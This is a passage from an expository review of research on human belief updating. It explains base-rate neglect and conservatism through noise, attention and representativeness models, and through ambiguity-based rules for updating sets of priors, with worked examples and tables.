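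Participants finished with more confidence in the correct box when the beads that favoured it came late. They also changed their confidence less after beads that agreed with their current belief than after beads that contradicted it. Both patterns follow from a prior weight below 1, and the estimated weights were below 1 on average. The neglect was usually mild, and about 93 per cent of people in the first study had a d above roughly 0.75.

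A low d could have other causes, so consistency is a more telling test. Someone with a noisy prior should give different answers on different occasions after seeing the same beads. Ashinoff and colleagues measured how much answers varied when sequences were repeated, and found that this variation had a correlation of −0.46 with d, meaning that people who neglected the prior more were also less consistent. A rival explanation is that participants suspected the box might have changed partway through, which would make it sensible to discount older beads. The version of this explanation that Ashinoff and colleagues examined did not predict the correlation.

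They also checked whether careless answers could have lowered their estimates of d. Adding random error to simulated participants' answers did not systematically bias the estimates at realistic levels of error. People with a low d also did not have unusual response times, which inattention might have caused.

Forgetting the beads is an unlikely source of the noise, because every bead stayed on the screen. The model requires people to be unsure of the belief they have just formed, even though they could have worked it out again from the beads. That is plausible if most people adjust their last answer instead of starting again, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

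Ashinoff and colleagues excluded 28 people whose answers best fitted one of two simple rules, reasoning that these people had not engaged with the task. One of the rules was to go by the latest bead and ignore everything before it. But many people also ignore the prior completely in the cab problem, so the remaining sample cannot show whether noise explains the most extreme neglect.

### Noise in the answer

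Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, do not ask whether the noise affects the prior or the signal. In their model, a person deliberates, arrives at a noisy version of the correct answer, and shades it towards a default. On average,

answer = λ × correct answer + (1 − λ) × default

where λ is lower for people with more noise and for harder problems. The formula has no separate terms for the prior and the evidence, yet it can produce both biases. In the screening test, the correct answers are 30.8 per cent after a positive result and 2.7 per cent after a negative one. With λ = 0.7 and a default of 50 per cent, the person says 36.5 and 16.9 per cent. Solving for the two weights gives c = 0.38 and d = 0.49, so an experimenter would record severe conservatism and severe base-rate neglect, both from the same source.

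Enke and Graeber tested the idea by asking people how sure they were. In the main belief-updating experiment, 500 participants judged which of two bags some balls came from. Base rates ranged from 1 to 99 per cent, accuracies were 65, 75 or 90 per cent, and the number of balls was one, three or five. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Their cognitive uncertainty is 100 per cent minus that chance, and it was above zero for 93 per cent of answers.

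This measure tracks noise to some degree. When participants saw the same problem twice, those who were less certain changed their answers more (a correlation of 0.30). The less certain half of the answers were much closer to 50 per cent than the Bayesian answers were, while the median answers in the more certain half were fairly accurate. Enke and Graeber report that cognitive uncertainty predicted lower weights on both the base rate and the signal.

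Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder without changing the correct answers. In one version, participants had to work out each percentage from a short sum. In another, the accuracy of the signal was random within a known range. Both changes made people less certain and moved their answers further towards 50 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the experimenters controlled the difficulty. It shows that difficulty increases both biases, but it does not establish that people move their answers towards 50 per cent because they are aware of the noise, which Enke and Graeber leave as an open question.

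### Could it be careless answering?

Some of this pattern could appear even if nobody shaded anything. In 1994, the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu explained how random error in people's reports can make the same probability judgments look both too moderate and too extreme. The judgments look too moderate when researchers average the answers to questions with the same correct probability. They look too extreme when researchers instead group the cases in which people gave the same answer and count how often the event happened.

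A simple example reproduces the first result. Suppose the correct answer is 95 per cent, and errors in people's log odds are equally likely to be +2 or −2. Half of people then answer 99.3 per cent and half answer 72 per cent, for an average of 86 per cent. The errors are symmetrical in log odds, but a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, so the downward errors move the answer further than the upward ones and the average looks conservative.

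This affects the weights c and d less than it affects averages of probabilities. In log odds, the two errors in the example cancel exactly, so a regression on individual answers would correctly find no bias. An occasional random guess also has little effect on a median, yet the median answers of Enke and Graeber's less certain participants were heavily compressed too. Random guessing could explain those medians only if it were very common among the uncertain answers. Enke and Graeber had already used attention and comprehension checks to screen out 54 per cent of the people who tried to join the experiment.

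A related model, the Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, treats the error as part of the thinking. A person judges a probability by imagining a few cases and counting how many turn out a certain way. A handful of imagined cases is weak evidence, so the person corrects for it:

answer = (number of successes + β)/(number of cases + 2β)

If the true probability is 97 per cent, a person who imagines five cases, with β = 1, imagines 4.85 successes on average and answers 84 per cent. Enke and Graeber's formal model has the same structure, and the number of cases represents the precision of the person's thinking.

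None of these mechanisms can explain why people over-update on weak signals. If the prior is 50:50 and a card is 55 per cent accurate, any pull towards 50 per cent produces an answer below 55 per cent, but Augenblick and colleagues estimate that the average answer is above 55 per cent. Enke and Graeber could not have noticed this, because their least accurate signal was 65 per cent accurate, almost exactly the level at which people switched from over-updating to under-updating in the first card experiment.

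### Which noise produces which bias?

The four versions of the account lead to different predictions.

| What the person perceives with noise | Default | Signal weight c | Prior weight d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the signal only | A typical strength | Above 1 if weak, below 1 if strong | 1 |
| Strength and direction of the signal | No information | Below 1 | 1 |
| The prior | Even odds | 1 | Below 1 |
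| The final answer | 50% | Usually below 1 | Usually below 1 |

No row fits all the evidence. Noise in the final answer is the simplest explanation for both biases, but it implies that people with more of one bias have more of the other. Howe and colleagues measured both weights in each person and found no such relationship. Separate noise in the signal and the prior doesn't imply this relationship, but it also no longer traces the two biases to one cause.

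Noise in the final answer also fails to explain the cab problem. The correct answer is 41 per cent, and moving it towards 50 cannot turn it into 80. Noise in the prior could produce 80, but only if people perceive the 15 per cent so poorly that they ignore it while perceiving the witness's 80 per cent almost perfectly, even though both are plain numbers in the same short text. The amount of noise would also have to depend on the story, because Kopp's participants neglected the base rate with taxis but not with urns, and the theory does not predict this difference.

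The noise account also leaves the effect of sample size unexplained. Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky had found before them. The power function does not explain this shortfall, because it was about the same at every strength.

The amount of base-rate neglect also varies more than we would expect from the theory. In the card experiment with varied priors, d was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the method, compared with 0.43 in Benjamin's pooled results for paid participants. Showing the prior as a number of decks may have made it easier to grasp, which would fit the noise account. But neglect appeared only when the signal was strong, and noise in the prior should matter however strong the signal is.

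The theory is flexible because it leaves the default largely unspecified. Enke and Graeber say they have no theory of what determines it and assume only that it is somewhere in the middle. Augenblick and colleagues offer only a general idea of where the typical signal strength comes from, and the switch point in their experiments ranged from 55 to 68 per cent. The lower figure for basketball makes sense if people adapt to a setting where most signals are weak, but the researchers estimated it from the results rather than predicting it.

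The choice of default can reverse the prediction. Shading a prior towards even odds produces base-rate neglect, but a doctor who mostly sees conditions with a base rate of 1 per cent has no obvious reason to treat even odds as typical. If this doctor shades halfway towards 1 per cent in log odds, a base rate of 10 per cent counts as about 3 per cent, and the doctor's estimate after a positive test is too low instead of too high. To predict neglect, the theory must explain why people would start from even odds when their experience suggests a different default.

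Researchers can reduce this freedom by fixing the default in advance or by shifting it experimentally. One proposal sets the default at one divided by the number of possibilities, or a third for three suspects. In an earlier version of their paper, Enke and Graeber reported experiments designed to shift both the default and the amount of uncertainty. A similar experiment could give people mostly weak or mostly strong signals and check whether the switch point shifts accordingly.

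The noise account also does not easily explain why some people neglect the base rate confidently. If people discount the prior because they are unsure of it, those who discount it most should be hesitant. But in Esponda and colleagues' experiment, the people who ignored the base rate seemed too sure of themselves to learn from feedback. This does not refute the theory, because people could discount the prior automatically, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from cognitive uncertainty.

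Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, treats noisy approximation as one of five ways people simplify hard problems, and notes that nobody has yet combined them in a single model. Another is giving too much weight to whatever stands out. Something like this seems necessary to explain the clusters in the data, where some people ignore the prior completely and others use nearly all of it, because independent noise would spread people out around an average. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that clusters can arise when a problem contains only a few numbers and some people attend to the prior, some to the signal and some to both.

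## Can representativeness and selective attention explain both biases?

One kind of explanation for why answers cluster starts with what people think about when they answer. In the oldest theory of this kind, Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness, people judge how probable a hypothesis is by how closely the evidence resembles it.

### Judging by resemblance

Representativeness leads to base-rate neglect because resemblance does not depend on how common something is. Tom W. is just as similar to a computer science student whether the university has ten of them or a thousand. Someone who uses that similarity to judge how likely he is to study computer science therefore ignores the base rate.

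Representativeness explains much less of conservatism. It does account for the effect of sample size, because 4 Xs and 2 Os resemble a deck that is two-thirds Xs just as well as 40 Xs and 20 Os do. But people are also somewhat conservative after a single chip, and representativeness doesn't explain that. A red chip resembles the mostly red bag, so judging by resemblance should, if anything, make people too confident, as it did with Tom W.

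Grether designed his 1980 experiment so that resemblance and Bayes' rule would sometimes favour different answers. One cage held four balls marked N and two marked G, and the other held three of each. Participants saw six draws, so a sample could match the contents of a cage exactly. A sample of four Ns and two Gs matches the first cage, but that cage is only 1.4 times as likely as the second to produce it. If the first cage had a prior probability of one third, the sample still came from the second with a probability of 59 per cent. Grether found that participants gave the prior less weight than the sample, as representativeness implies, but did not ignore it.

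### Distinctive cases come to mind first

In 2010, the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned representativeness into a formal theory of what people recall. In their account, people recall only a few cases, starting with the most distinctive. A case is distinctive of a group if it is much more common in that group than elsewhere, even if it is rare in the group itself.

Suppose that 10 per cent of people in Ireland have red hair, 40 per cent have light hair and 50 per cent have dark hair, compared with 1, 14 and 85 per cent worldwide. Red hair is ten times as common in Ireland as in the world, light hair is about three times as common, and dark hair is less common. If only the two most distinctive types, red and light, come to mind, a person estimates the share of redheads in Ireland as 10/(10 + 40), or 20 per cent, which is twice the true figure.

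Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, apply a smoother version of this idea to updating. They measure how representative a hypothesis is by dividing the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis by the evidence's overall probability. In their model, people multiply each likelihood by this ratio raised to a power θ, which is zero for a Bayesian. The overall probability is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels out, and the person counts the evidence 1 + θ times. In Grether's rule, this means c = 1 + θ and d = 1.

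This version therefore produces neither bias. It makes people overweight the evidence, the opposite of conservatism, and leaves the weight on the prior unchanged. It can still look like base-rate neglect. In the screening test, a person with θ = 1 answers 64 per cent after a positive result, which is much too high, and someone who neglects the base rate would also answer too high. But after a negative result this person answers 0.7 per cent, below the correct 2.7, whereas someone who neglects the base rate would answer above 2.7.

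In the cab problem, a θ of 1.25 gives the usual answer of 80 per cent. If half the cabs are Green, the same θ gives 96 per cent, but people still typically say 80. The older, informal idea that people ignore the base rate fits these answers better.

### The same numbers in two stories

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, treat resemblance as only one of several things that people might notice. Two groups solved problems with identical numbers. In the first problem, given to 480 people, urn A is 80 per cent green and urn B is 80 per cent blue. A computer picks urn A with probability 25 per cent and urn B with probability 75 per cent, then draws a green ball from the urn it picked. In the second, given to 199 people, 25 per cent of cabs are Green, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says the cab was Green. The probability that the ball came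 from urn A, or that the cab was Green, is 57 per cent. Participants earned a bonus for answering within five percentage points of that figure.

The average answer to the urn problem was 52 per cent, slightly too low, but answers clustered at 25, 50 and 80 per cent. In the cab problem, many more people said 80, hardly anyone said 50, and the average was too high. When the same people answered both versions, much of the shift came from those who gave the base rate for the urns and the witness's accuracy for the cabs.

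Bordalo and colleagues explain the clusters by assuming that each person attends to some features of the problem and uses only the numbers that go with them. In the urn problem, this gives four possible answers.

| What the person attends to | Answer | Signal weight c | Prior weight d | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which urn the computer picked | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The ball's colour, or whether it matches the urn | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
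| Both the urn and the colour | 57% | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, a feature attracts attention through its contrast and its prominence. Contrast measures how sharply the feature favours one hypothesis. It equals the difference between the hypotheses' probabilities, judged by that feature alone, divided by their sum. For the urn selection, it is (0.75 − 0.25)/1, or 0.5. Someone who uses both numbers compares the products 0.20 and 0.15, and the contrast is only 0.14 because the prior and the ball nearly cancel out. This makes the correct method less likely to attract attention. Prominence is how strongly the wording brings a feature to mind.

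A group of people from the first two rows would have average weights below 1 on both the prior and the signal, even though nobody partly discounts either one. The group would seem to show conservatism or base-rate neglect depending on which feature more people noticed. With a 50:50 prior, non-updaters lower the average c in the same way. If three in ten people ignore a chip and the rest use it correctly, the average c is 0.7, which matches Benjamin's pooled estimate for one chip.

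To test the effect of contrast, Bordalo and colleagues set the prior at 15 per cent and made the ball's colour either 70 or 90 per cent accurate as a signal of the urn. The higher accuracy raises the contrast of the colour from 0.4 to 0.8, while the contrast of the urn selection stays at 0.7. The share of people who answered with the signal's accuracy rose from 15.5 to 22.8 per cent, and the share who answered with the base rate fell from 32.8 to 23.4 per cent. The share near the correct answer barely changed. The odds implied by the average answer only doubled, when they should have nearly quadrupled, so an experimenter looking at averages would have found conservatism.

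Two further tests changed only the wording. In one, the urns became a Green Jar and a Blue Jar, and participants read that a marble matched the colour of its jar about 80 per cent of the time. The ratio of answers at the signal's accuracy to answers at the base rate was 2.2, compared with 0.8 under the original wording. In the other test, participants read that the witness in the cab problem was "very unreliable" and right "only about 80%" of the time, while a "large majority" of cabs were Blue. More people then answered with the base rate and fewer with the witness's accuracy. The cab result is harder to interpret than the jar result, because a participant could reasonably take "very unreliable" as a reason to distrust the witness.

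Bordalo and colleagues also found that a second green ball barely changed people's answers. The correct answer after two green balls is 84 per cent, but the average answer was 52.6 per cent, only 1.4 points higher than after one. When participants saw five green balls and four blue, which is the same evidence as one green ball, the share who answered with the base rate rose from 26.5 to 39.8 per cent. In the model, people can attend to only a few features at once, so mixed draws make it harder to notice that there are more green balls and easier to ignore the sample. This accounts for the effect of sample size, which noise does not easily explain.

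The model still cannot explain why people over-update on weak signals, as Augenblick and colleagues found. If the bags are equally likely and a card is 55 per cent accurate, it predicts that people will answer 55 per cent if they notice the card and 50 per cent if they don't. The model also suggests that people who ignore the prior should tend to use the evidence, and vice versa, but Howe and colleagues found no such pattern. People who notice both or neither would weaken the pattern, but to eliminate it they would have to be about as common as people who notice only one.

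### When there are more than two possibilities

Most experiments on these biases offer only two hypotheses. Ba and colleagues varied the number in an online version of the bookbag task with 3,856 people. Each participant saw between 2 and 11 bags with different mixes of red and blue balls and, after a single draw, gave a probability for every bag. They completed 8 to 15 of these tasks and could earn $10 for being within three points of the correct answer on one of them.

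To compare tasks with different numbers of bags, Ba and colleagues used the answers to calculate the share of red balls that each person expected in the chosen bag, then checked whether it had moved further than Bayes' rule implies. People under-updated on average when there were two equally likely bags, but most over-updated when there were three, and the excess grew with the number of bags.

They explain this with a two-stage model. People first attend to the hypotheses most representative of the evidence, which inflates the probability of those hypotheses according to the formula with θ. Noise then pulls the answer towards equal probabilities for all the bags, as in Enke and Graeber's formula, with a weight of λ on the result of the first stage. They estimated θ at 0.85 and λ at 0.70 from the experiments.

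Suppose there are five equally likely bags and someone draws a red ball. With these estimates, the model gives the following probabilities.

| Share of red in the bag | Correct answer | After the attention stage | After the noise stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 47% | 39% |
| 70% | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| 30% | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 7% |

When attention and noise are combined, the final answers are too high for both the reddest bag and the bluest one. Attention alone would make the bluest bag's probability too low, and noise alone would make the reddest bag's too low. Ba and colleagues report that participants' answers showed the combined pattern.

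With only the 90 and 10 per cent bags, the same calculation gives the redder bag a probability of 84 per cent. The correct answer is 90, so the person under-updates. With five bags, the person expects 66.3 per cent red instead of 66.0, a very slight over-update. This is partly because the three middle bags make a red ball less informative about the overall mix, but people still concentrate on the reddest bag.

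The number of different mixes seems to matter more than the number of bags. Phillips and Edwards found conservatism with ten bags that came in only two mixes. Ba and colleagues suggest that people group identical bags together, though they did not test this.

In the more complex tasks, the combined model captured 92 per cent of the predictable variation that Bayes' rule missed, compared with 36 per cent for noise alone. With two bags, noise alone did as well as the full model. There is also some direct evidence about attention. After seeing the ball, participants attended overwhelmingly to the most representative bag, and restricting their attention made them over-update more. In a version with five bags that removed the cue of resemblance, they under-updated on average, so having more bags does not by itself cause over-updating.

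However, the estimates fit some tasks better than others. With one bag 70 per cent red and the other 30 per cent red, the model predicts an answer of 73 per cent after a red ball, above the correct 70, but participants under-updated with nearly all the two-bag mixes. The model presumably needs different values of θ and λ to fit two bags well.

In this theory, base-rate neglect comes from the noise stage. When one of two bags had a prior of 70 per cent, people over-updated on weak signals that contradicted the prior. After signals that agreed with it, they updated in the wrong direction almost 30 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as after other signals. A pull towards even odds explains both results. The part of the theory based on representativeness therefore explains why people over-update when there are many possibilities, while noise is the main explanation for conservatism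 and base-rate neglect.

### Attending to some features more than others

The strength of a signal usually depends on several features, and people may notice some more than others. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) propose that people start with an impression of a signal's strength based on experience, then adjust it for each feature according to how much attention they pay to that feature. If only one feature varies and they adjust too little for it, they over-update on weak signals and under-update on strong ones, as in the noise account.

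With more than one feature, the pattern does not always hold. For example, suppose people notice how far the red chips are ahead of the blue ones but assume that the bags have a typical mix of 70:30. If the mix is really 55:45, each extra red chip provides about a quarter of the evidence they think it does. They will over-update whether red is ahead by one chip or by ten, because neglecting one feature (the mix) makes them too sensitive to another (the lead). Bastianello and Imas report that a series of experiments supports the model, including its account of attention.

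The theory is meant to cover forecasts as well as judgments about bags. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, a 2025 presentation, notes that surveys of economic forecasts mostly find over-updating, especially over long horizons and for changes that soon fade, while experiments on inference mostly find under-updating. These studies differ in many ways, including who takes part and what kind of information they receive, so the contrast could have several causes.

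Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, removed many of these differences by studying both tasks in the same setting. Participants under-updated when they inferred an underlying state from a signal, but over-updated on the same signals when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different simplifying rules in the two tasks.

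An example with two equally likely bags, one 70 per cent red and the other 70 per cent blue, shows why this is surprising. After one red chip is drawn, the probability that it came from the mostly red bag is 70 per cent. The bag could still be either one, so the probability that the next chip (drawn with replacement) will be red is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Someone with c = 0.5 gives the mostly red bag a probability of only 60 per cent. If they based their forecast on that belief, they would say 54 per cent, which is too low. But if they ignore the other bag and forecast as though the chip had certainly come from the mostly red one, they will say 70 per cent, which is much too high.

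Conservatism about the state would carry over to the forecasts, so it cannot explain them. People seem to answer the forecasting question without first working out how likely each state is. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that forecasting draws more attention to the signal, which would fit their theory, but they did not test this. Fan and colleagues' result also limits what we can learn from c. A low c may describe how people answer questions about bags but not how they would act on the same evidence.

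### Can salience explain anything?

A feature is salient if it attracts attention, so a researcher can easily decide what was salient after seeing how people answered. The researcher can then say that the wording made the base rate prominent if people used it, and that it didn't if people ignored it. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not derive prominence from anything more basic in their theory. The researcher also has to choose which features to include.

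Their best defence is that they predicted a mistake they believe nobody had documented. The usual question is whether the ball came from urn A or urn B. They predicted that if the question named only urn A, some people would forget about urn B and give the probability that the computer picks A and draws a green ball, which is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. A green ball is evidence for urn A, yet this answer is below the 25 per cent base rate. The share of people who gave it rose from 7.3 to 19.2 per cent when the question left out urn B.

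Many more people answered correctly when Bordalo and colleagues stated the problem as frequencies and named both urns. The same change, naming only urn A, almost undid this benefit and made 20 per cent the most common answer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's frequency format seems to help only if people also remember to consider the alternative.

Bordalo and colleagues also planned in advance how to measure attention directly, instead of inferring it from the answers. They asked participants to explain their reasoning in their own words and to pick the features they had considered from a list. People who picked only the choice of urn were 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. People who picked only the colour or the match were 41 points more likely to answer with the signal's accuracy. Participants picked these features after answering, so some may have been justifying a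 number they had reached in another way. The written explanations are less open to this problem, and they also helped predict the answers, though less strongly.

These measures are imperfect. When the wording emphasised matching, the share of people who reported attending to both the urn and the colour fell from 22 to 4 per cent, but the ratio of correct answers to answers at the base rate fell only modestly. Some people apparently reached the right answer without reporting the attention that the theory requires.

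Ba and colleagues have less freedom to decide what is salient, because they calculate representativeness from the contents of the bags. They also preregistered their experiments. Their plan left answers that moved in the wrong direction out of most of the analysis. This could have exaggerated over-updating, but the results were much the same with those answers included. They also tested whether the model could fit made-up data almost as easily as real data, which would mean that it could explain nearly anything. It was only slightly more flexible than either of its stages alone. But the formula applies only when the hypotheses and likelihoods are explicit, and it gives the same prediction for an urn problem and a taxi problem with the same numbers.

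The hardest part is still predicting how a new story will affect people's use of the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman's participants used the base rate more when it described accidents instead of cabs, which Bordalo and colleagues attribute to prominence. A similar change did not help Kopp's participants. A theory of prominence can accommodate both results, but nobody has yet used one to predict which stories will make people use the base rate.

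## What is a set of priors, and how can it be updated?

Some people may never settle on one prior. Someone who reads that 15 per cent of a city's cabs are Green may still wonder how many Green cabs were on the road that night, and several answers may seem plausible. Economists describe this person with a set of priors, which contains every probability distribution the person cannot rule out before seeing the evidence. Theories of noise and attention instead assume the base rate gives a person one prior, which the person then misperceives or overlooks.

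### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green (black or yellow in his version) in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and a correct bet on its colour pays $100. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but the same people often prefer a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or green".

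No single probability distribution fits both preferences. Preferring red to blue implies that red is more probable than blue. But "blue or green" and "red or green" both win on green, so preferring the first implies that blue is more probable than red.

The choices make sense if people care about how much they know. The chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg called this difference ambiguity, a property of information that depends on the amount, type, reliability and agreement of the evidence. He argued that a probability cannot express it, because a person who has used all the evidence to judge which colour is more likely can still ask how far to trust that judgment. Many people kept to their choices after he showed them the inconsistency, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms the choices violate. Others, such as Paul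 Samuelson, obeyed the axioms or said they would.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that people with a set of priors judge each bet by its worst case. The worst-case chance of winning is one third for a bet on red, zero for blue, two thirds for "blue or green", and one third for "red or green". The rule therefore reproduces both of the usual preferences, for red over blue and for "blue or green" over "red or green".

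Not everyone dislikes ambiguity. Suleymanov (2025) points out in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* that many people in experiments are indifferent between the three colours, as they would be if each had a probability of one third. They might still have a set of priors, with equal probabilities as their benchmark prior, or initial best guess. Their bets would then look like those of someone with a single prior until new evidence arrived.

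### Why uncertainty about the prior is not enough

A Bayesian who is unsure of a base rate should not rely on it less for that reason, so uncertainty about base rates does not immediately explain base-rate neglect.

Suppose a juror has two records of a city's cabs. In one, 10 per cent of the cabs are Green, and in the other, 30 per cent are. The juror thinks the two records are equally likely to be right. A witness who is 80 per cent accurate then says the cab in the case was Green.

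| Share of Green cabs | Weight before the report | Chance of a "Green" report | Weight after the report | Chance that the cab was Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 26% | 0.41 | 31% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 38% | 0.59 | 63% |

Counting cabs as before gives a posterior of 8/26 if the share is 10 per cent and 24/38 if it is 30 per cent. The report was more probable under the higher share, so the record showing that share gains weight, and the weights become 26/64 and 38/64. The weighted average of the two posteriors is 50 per cent. A juror who started with a prior of 20 per cent, the average of the two records, would also say 50 per cent.

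The two answers always agree. Let prior i give Green a probability of qᵢ and have a weight of wᵢ. The witness says "Green" with probability a if the cab was Green and b if it was Blue. Under prior i, the probability of the report is

mᵢ = a × qᵢ + b × (1 − qᵢ)

Bayes' rule gives a posterior of a × qᵢ/mᵢ and a new weight of wᵢ × mᵢ/M, where M is the weighted average of all the mᵢ. When we multiply the posterior by its weight, mᵢ cancels and leaves a × wᵢ × qᵢ/M. Adding these up over all the priors gives

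average posterior = a × q̄/(a × q̄ + b × (1 − q̄))

where q̄ is the mean prior. This is Bayes' rule applied to the mean prior alone. The spread of the priors does not appear in it, so a juror torn between shares of 0 and 40 per cent would say 50 too. Chan and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive and use it as the benchmark for their experiment on confidence in the prior.

Uncertainty about the prior affects what a juror learns from one case about the next. If the cab turns out to have been Green, the 30 per cent record becomes three times as credible as the other, and the chance that the next accident involves a Green cab rises from 20 to 25 per cent. A juror who was certain that the chance was 20 per cent would keep the same estimate.

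The result also depends on updating the weights. A juror who updates both priors but keeps each weight at one half answers 47 per cent after a "Green" report and 6.2 per cent after a "Blue" one. The Bayesian answers are 50 and 5.9 per cent, so this juror is very mildly conservative (c = 0.94). Anyone who attributes larger biases to ambiguity has to explain how people depart from the Bayesian procedure.

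### Four rules for a set

Now suppose the juror considers every share from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, with 20 per cent as the benchmark, but cannot say how plausible each one is. The juror then has no weights with which to average the shares, and theorists disagree about what to do instead.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, supports applying Bayes' rule to every prior and keeping all the results, which economists call full Bayesian updating. Under this rule, the juror's probability that the cab was Green runs from 31 to 63 per cent after a "Green" report. Pires concedes that the rule keeps priors under which the evidence was very improbable, but defends it as suitable for a cautious person, who would not reject a prior without being sure it was wrong.

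Maximum likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) develop in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, keeps only the priors that make the evidence most probable. Of the shares of Green cabs the juror considers possible, 30 per cent makes a "Green" report most probable, so the juror discards the others and puts the probability that the cab was Green at 63 per cent.

In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) finds both rules unsatisfactory. He imagines an investor who consults three forecasters and then learns that the economy is not growing, which they had given probabilities of 42, 83 and 92 per cent. Full Bayesian updating treats all three forecasters alike, while maximum likelihood updating ignores the one who said 83 per cent, although that forecast was nearly as good as the best. Kovach's rule keeps a prior if the probability it gave to the evidence is at least a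 fraction ρ of the highest probability that any prior gave. When ρ is 0, the rule keeps every prior, and when ρ is 1, it keeps only those that gave the evidence the highest probability.

With ρ = 0.8, the juror keeps a share after a "Green" report if the probability of that report under the share is at least 0.8 × 38, or 30.4 per cent. The juror therefore drops shares below about 17 per cent, and the rest give posteriors from 46 to 63 per cent. After a "Blue" report, the juror keeps every share.

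Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, also takes a middle course, but shrinks the whole set towards the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability instead of removing those that gave it the lowest. Kovach objects that, when priors differ in more than one respect, this method can discard a prior that gave the evidence a probability of 80 per cent and keep one that gave it 65 per cent.

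In Ortoleva's (2012) *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, a person has a single working prior and uses Bayes' rule unless the probability of the evidence was below some threshold. In that case, the person goes back to a wider list of priors, updates the weight on each, and adopts the prior with the highest weight. The juror's benchmark gives a "Green" report a probability of 32 per cent. With an unrealistically high threshold of 40 per cent, and equal initial weights on all the shares, the juror would switch to a share of 30 per cent after "Green" but keep the benchmark after "Blue".

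| Rule | Chance of Green after a "Green" report | Chance of Green after a "Blue" report |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the 20% benchmark | 50% | 5.9% |
| Update every prior | 31–63% | 2.7–9.7% |
| Keep only the likeliest | 63% | 2.7% |
| Keep those above a threshold (ρ = 0.8) | 46–63% | 2.7–9.7% |
| Switch after a surprise (threshold of 40%) | 63% | 5.9% |

Two of these rules leave a range of probabilities, but experimenters usually ask for one number, so a theory based on these rules must also explain which number people give. Assuming that people judge bets by their worst case does not identify that number. After a "Green" report, a juror who updated every prior and judged bets this way would pay up to $31 for a ticket worth $100 if the cab was Green, and up to $37 for one worth $100 if it was Blue. These prices total $68, whereas prices based on a single probability would total $100.

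### Plans that do not survive the evidence

These rules conflict with dynamic consistency. A person is dynamically consistent if, when the evidence arrives, they still want to carry out the plan they made for that evidence. According to *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026), Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent way to update a single prior. Noor and Yang review a theorem showing that a dynamically consistent person behaves like a Bayesian with their own view of how the signals arise, which need not match the experimenter's numbers. Someone who distrusts the witness can therefore seem conservative to an experimenter and still carry out every plan.

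People with the usual preferences in Ellsberg's urn rank bets on "red or green" and "blue or green" in the opposite order to bets on red and blue. Suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it is not green. "Red or green" now wins only if the ball is red, and "blue or green" only if it is blue. Under consequentialism, the principle that only what can still happen matters, a person must now rank these two bets in the same order as red and blue, and so must abandon one of the two earlier rankings.

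Full Bayesian updating puts the chance of red between one third and 1, and the chance of blue between zero and two thirds. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case prefers red, and so abandons the plan to choose "blue or green". Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior with 60 blue balls and no green ones, because that prior makes "not green" certain. The chance of blue becomes two thirds, so the person abandons the plan to choose red. Pires explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler regard maximum likelihood updating as pessimistic because the person chooses as if they would have won the best prize had the evidence turned out differently, and so treats the evidence as a disappointment.

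Suleymanov considers someone who was indifferent between red and blue at the start. Dynamic consistency requires them to stay indifferent after hearing "not green". But the announcement suggests there are more blue balls than green ones. Since there are exactly 30 red balls, blue now seems the better bet.

The averaging result shows that a Bayesian has already allowed for this inference. Suppose the 60 uncertain balls are either all blue or all green, with equal probability. "Not green" is three times as probable if they are all blue, so the probability that they are all blue rises to three quarters. The chance that the ball is blue is then 3/4 × 2/3, or one half, the same as the chance that it is red. Blue is therefore no better a bet than red, even though the urn probably contains more blue balls. Maximum likelihood updating gives blue two thirds because it treats the more probable urn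 as certain.

A person who departs from dynamic consistency can lose money. For example, the juror might start from the 20 per cent benchmark, keep only the most likely prior after a report, and own a ticket that pays $100 if the cab was Green. Before hearing the witness, they expect the ticket to be worth $50 if the report is "Green", so they agree to sell it for $51 in that case. When the witness does say "Green", they sell the ticket as agreed, but they now value it at $63 and buy it back for $62, which leaves them with the same ticket and $11 less.

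Ortoleva's rule creates this problem only after a surprise. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that a person who almost always follows Bayes' rule and rarely changes priors risks only small losses of this kind. The drawback of Ortoleva's rule is its flexibility. Suleymanov notes that when every possibility has some chance of occurring, the rule permits almost any posterior, because the theorist can choose the wider list of priors and their weights.

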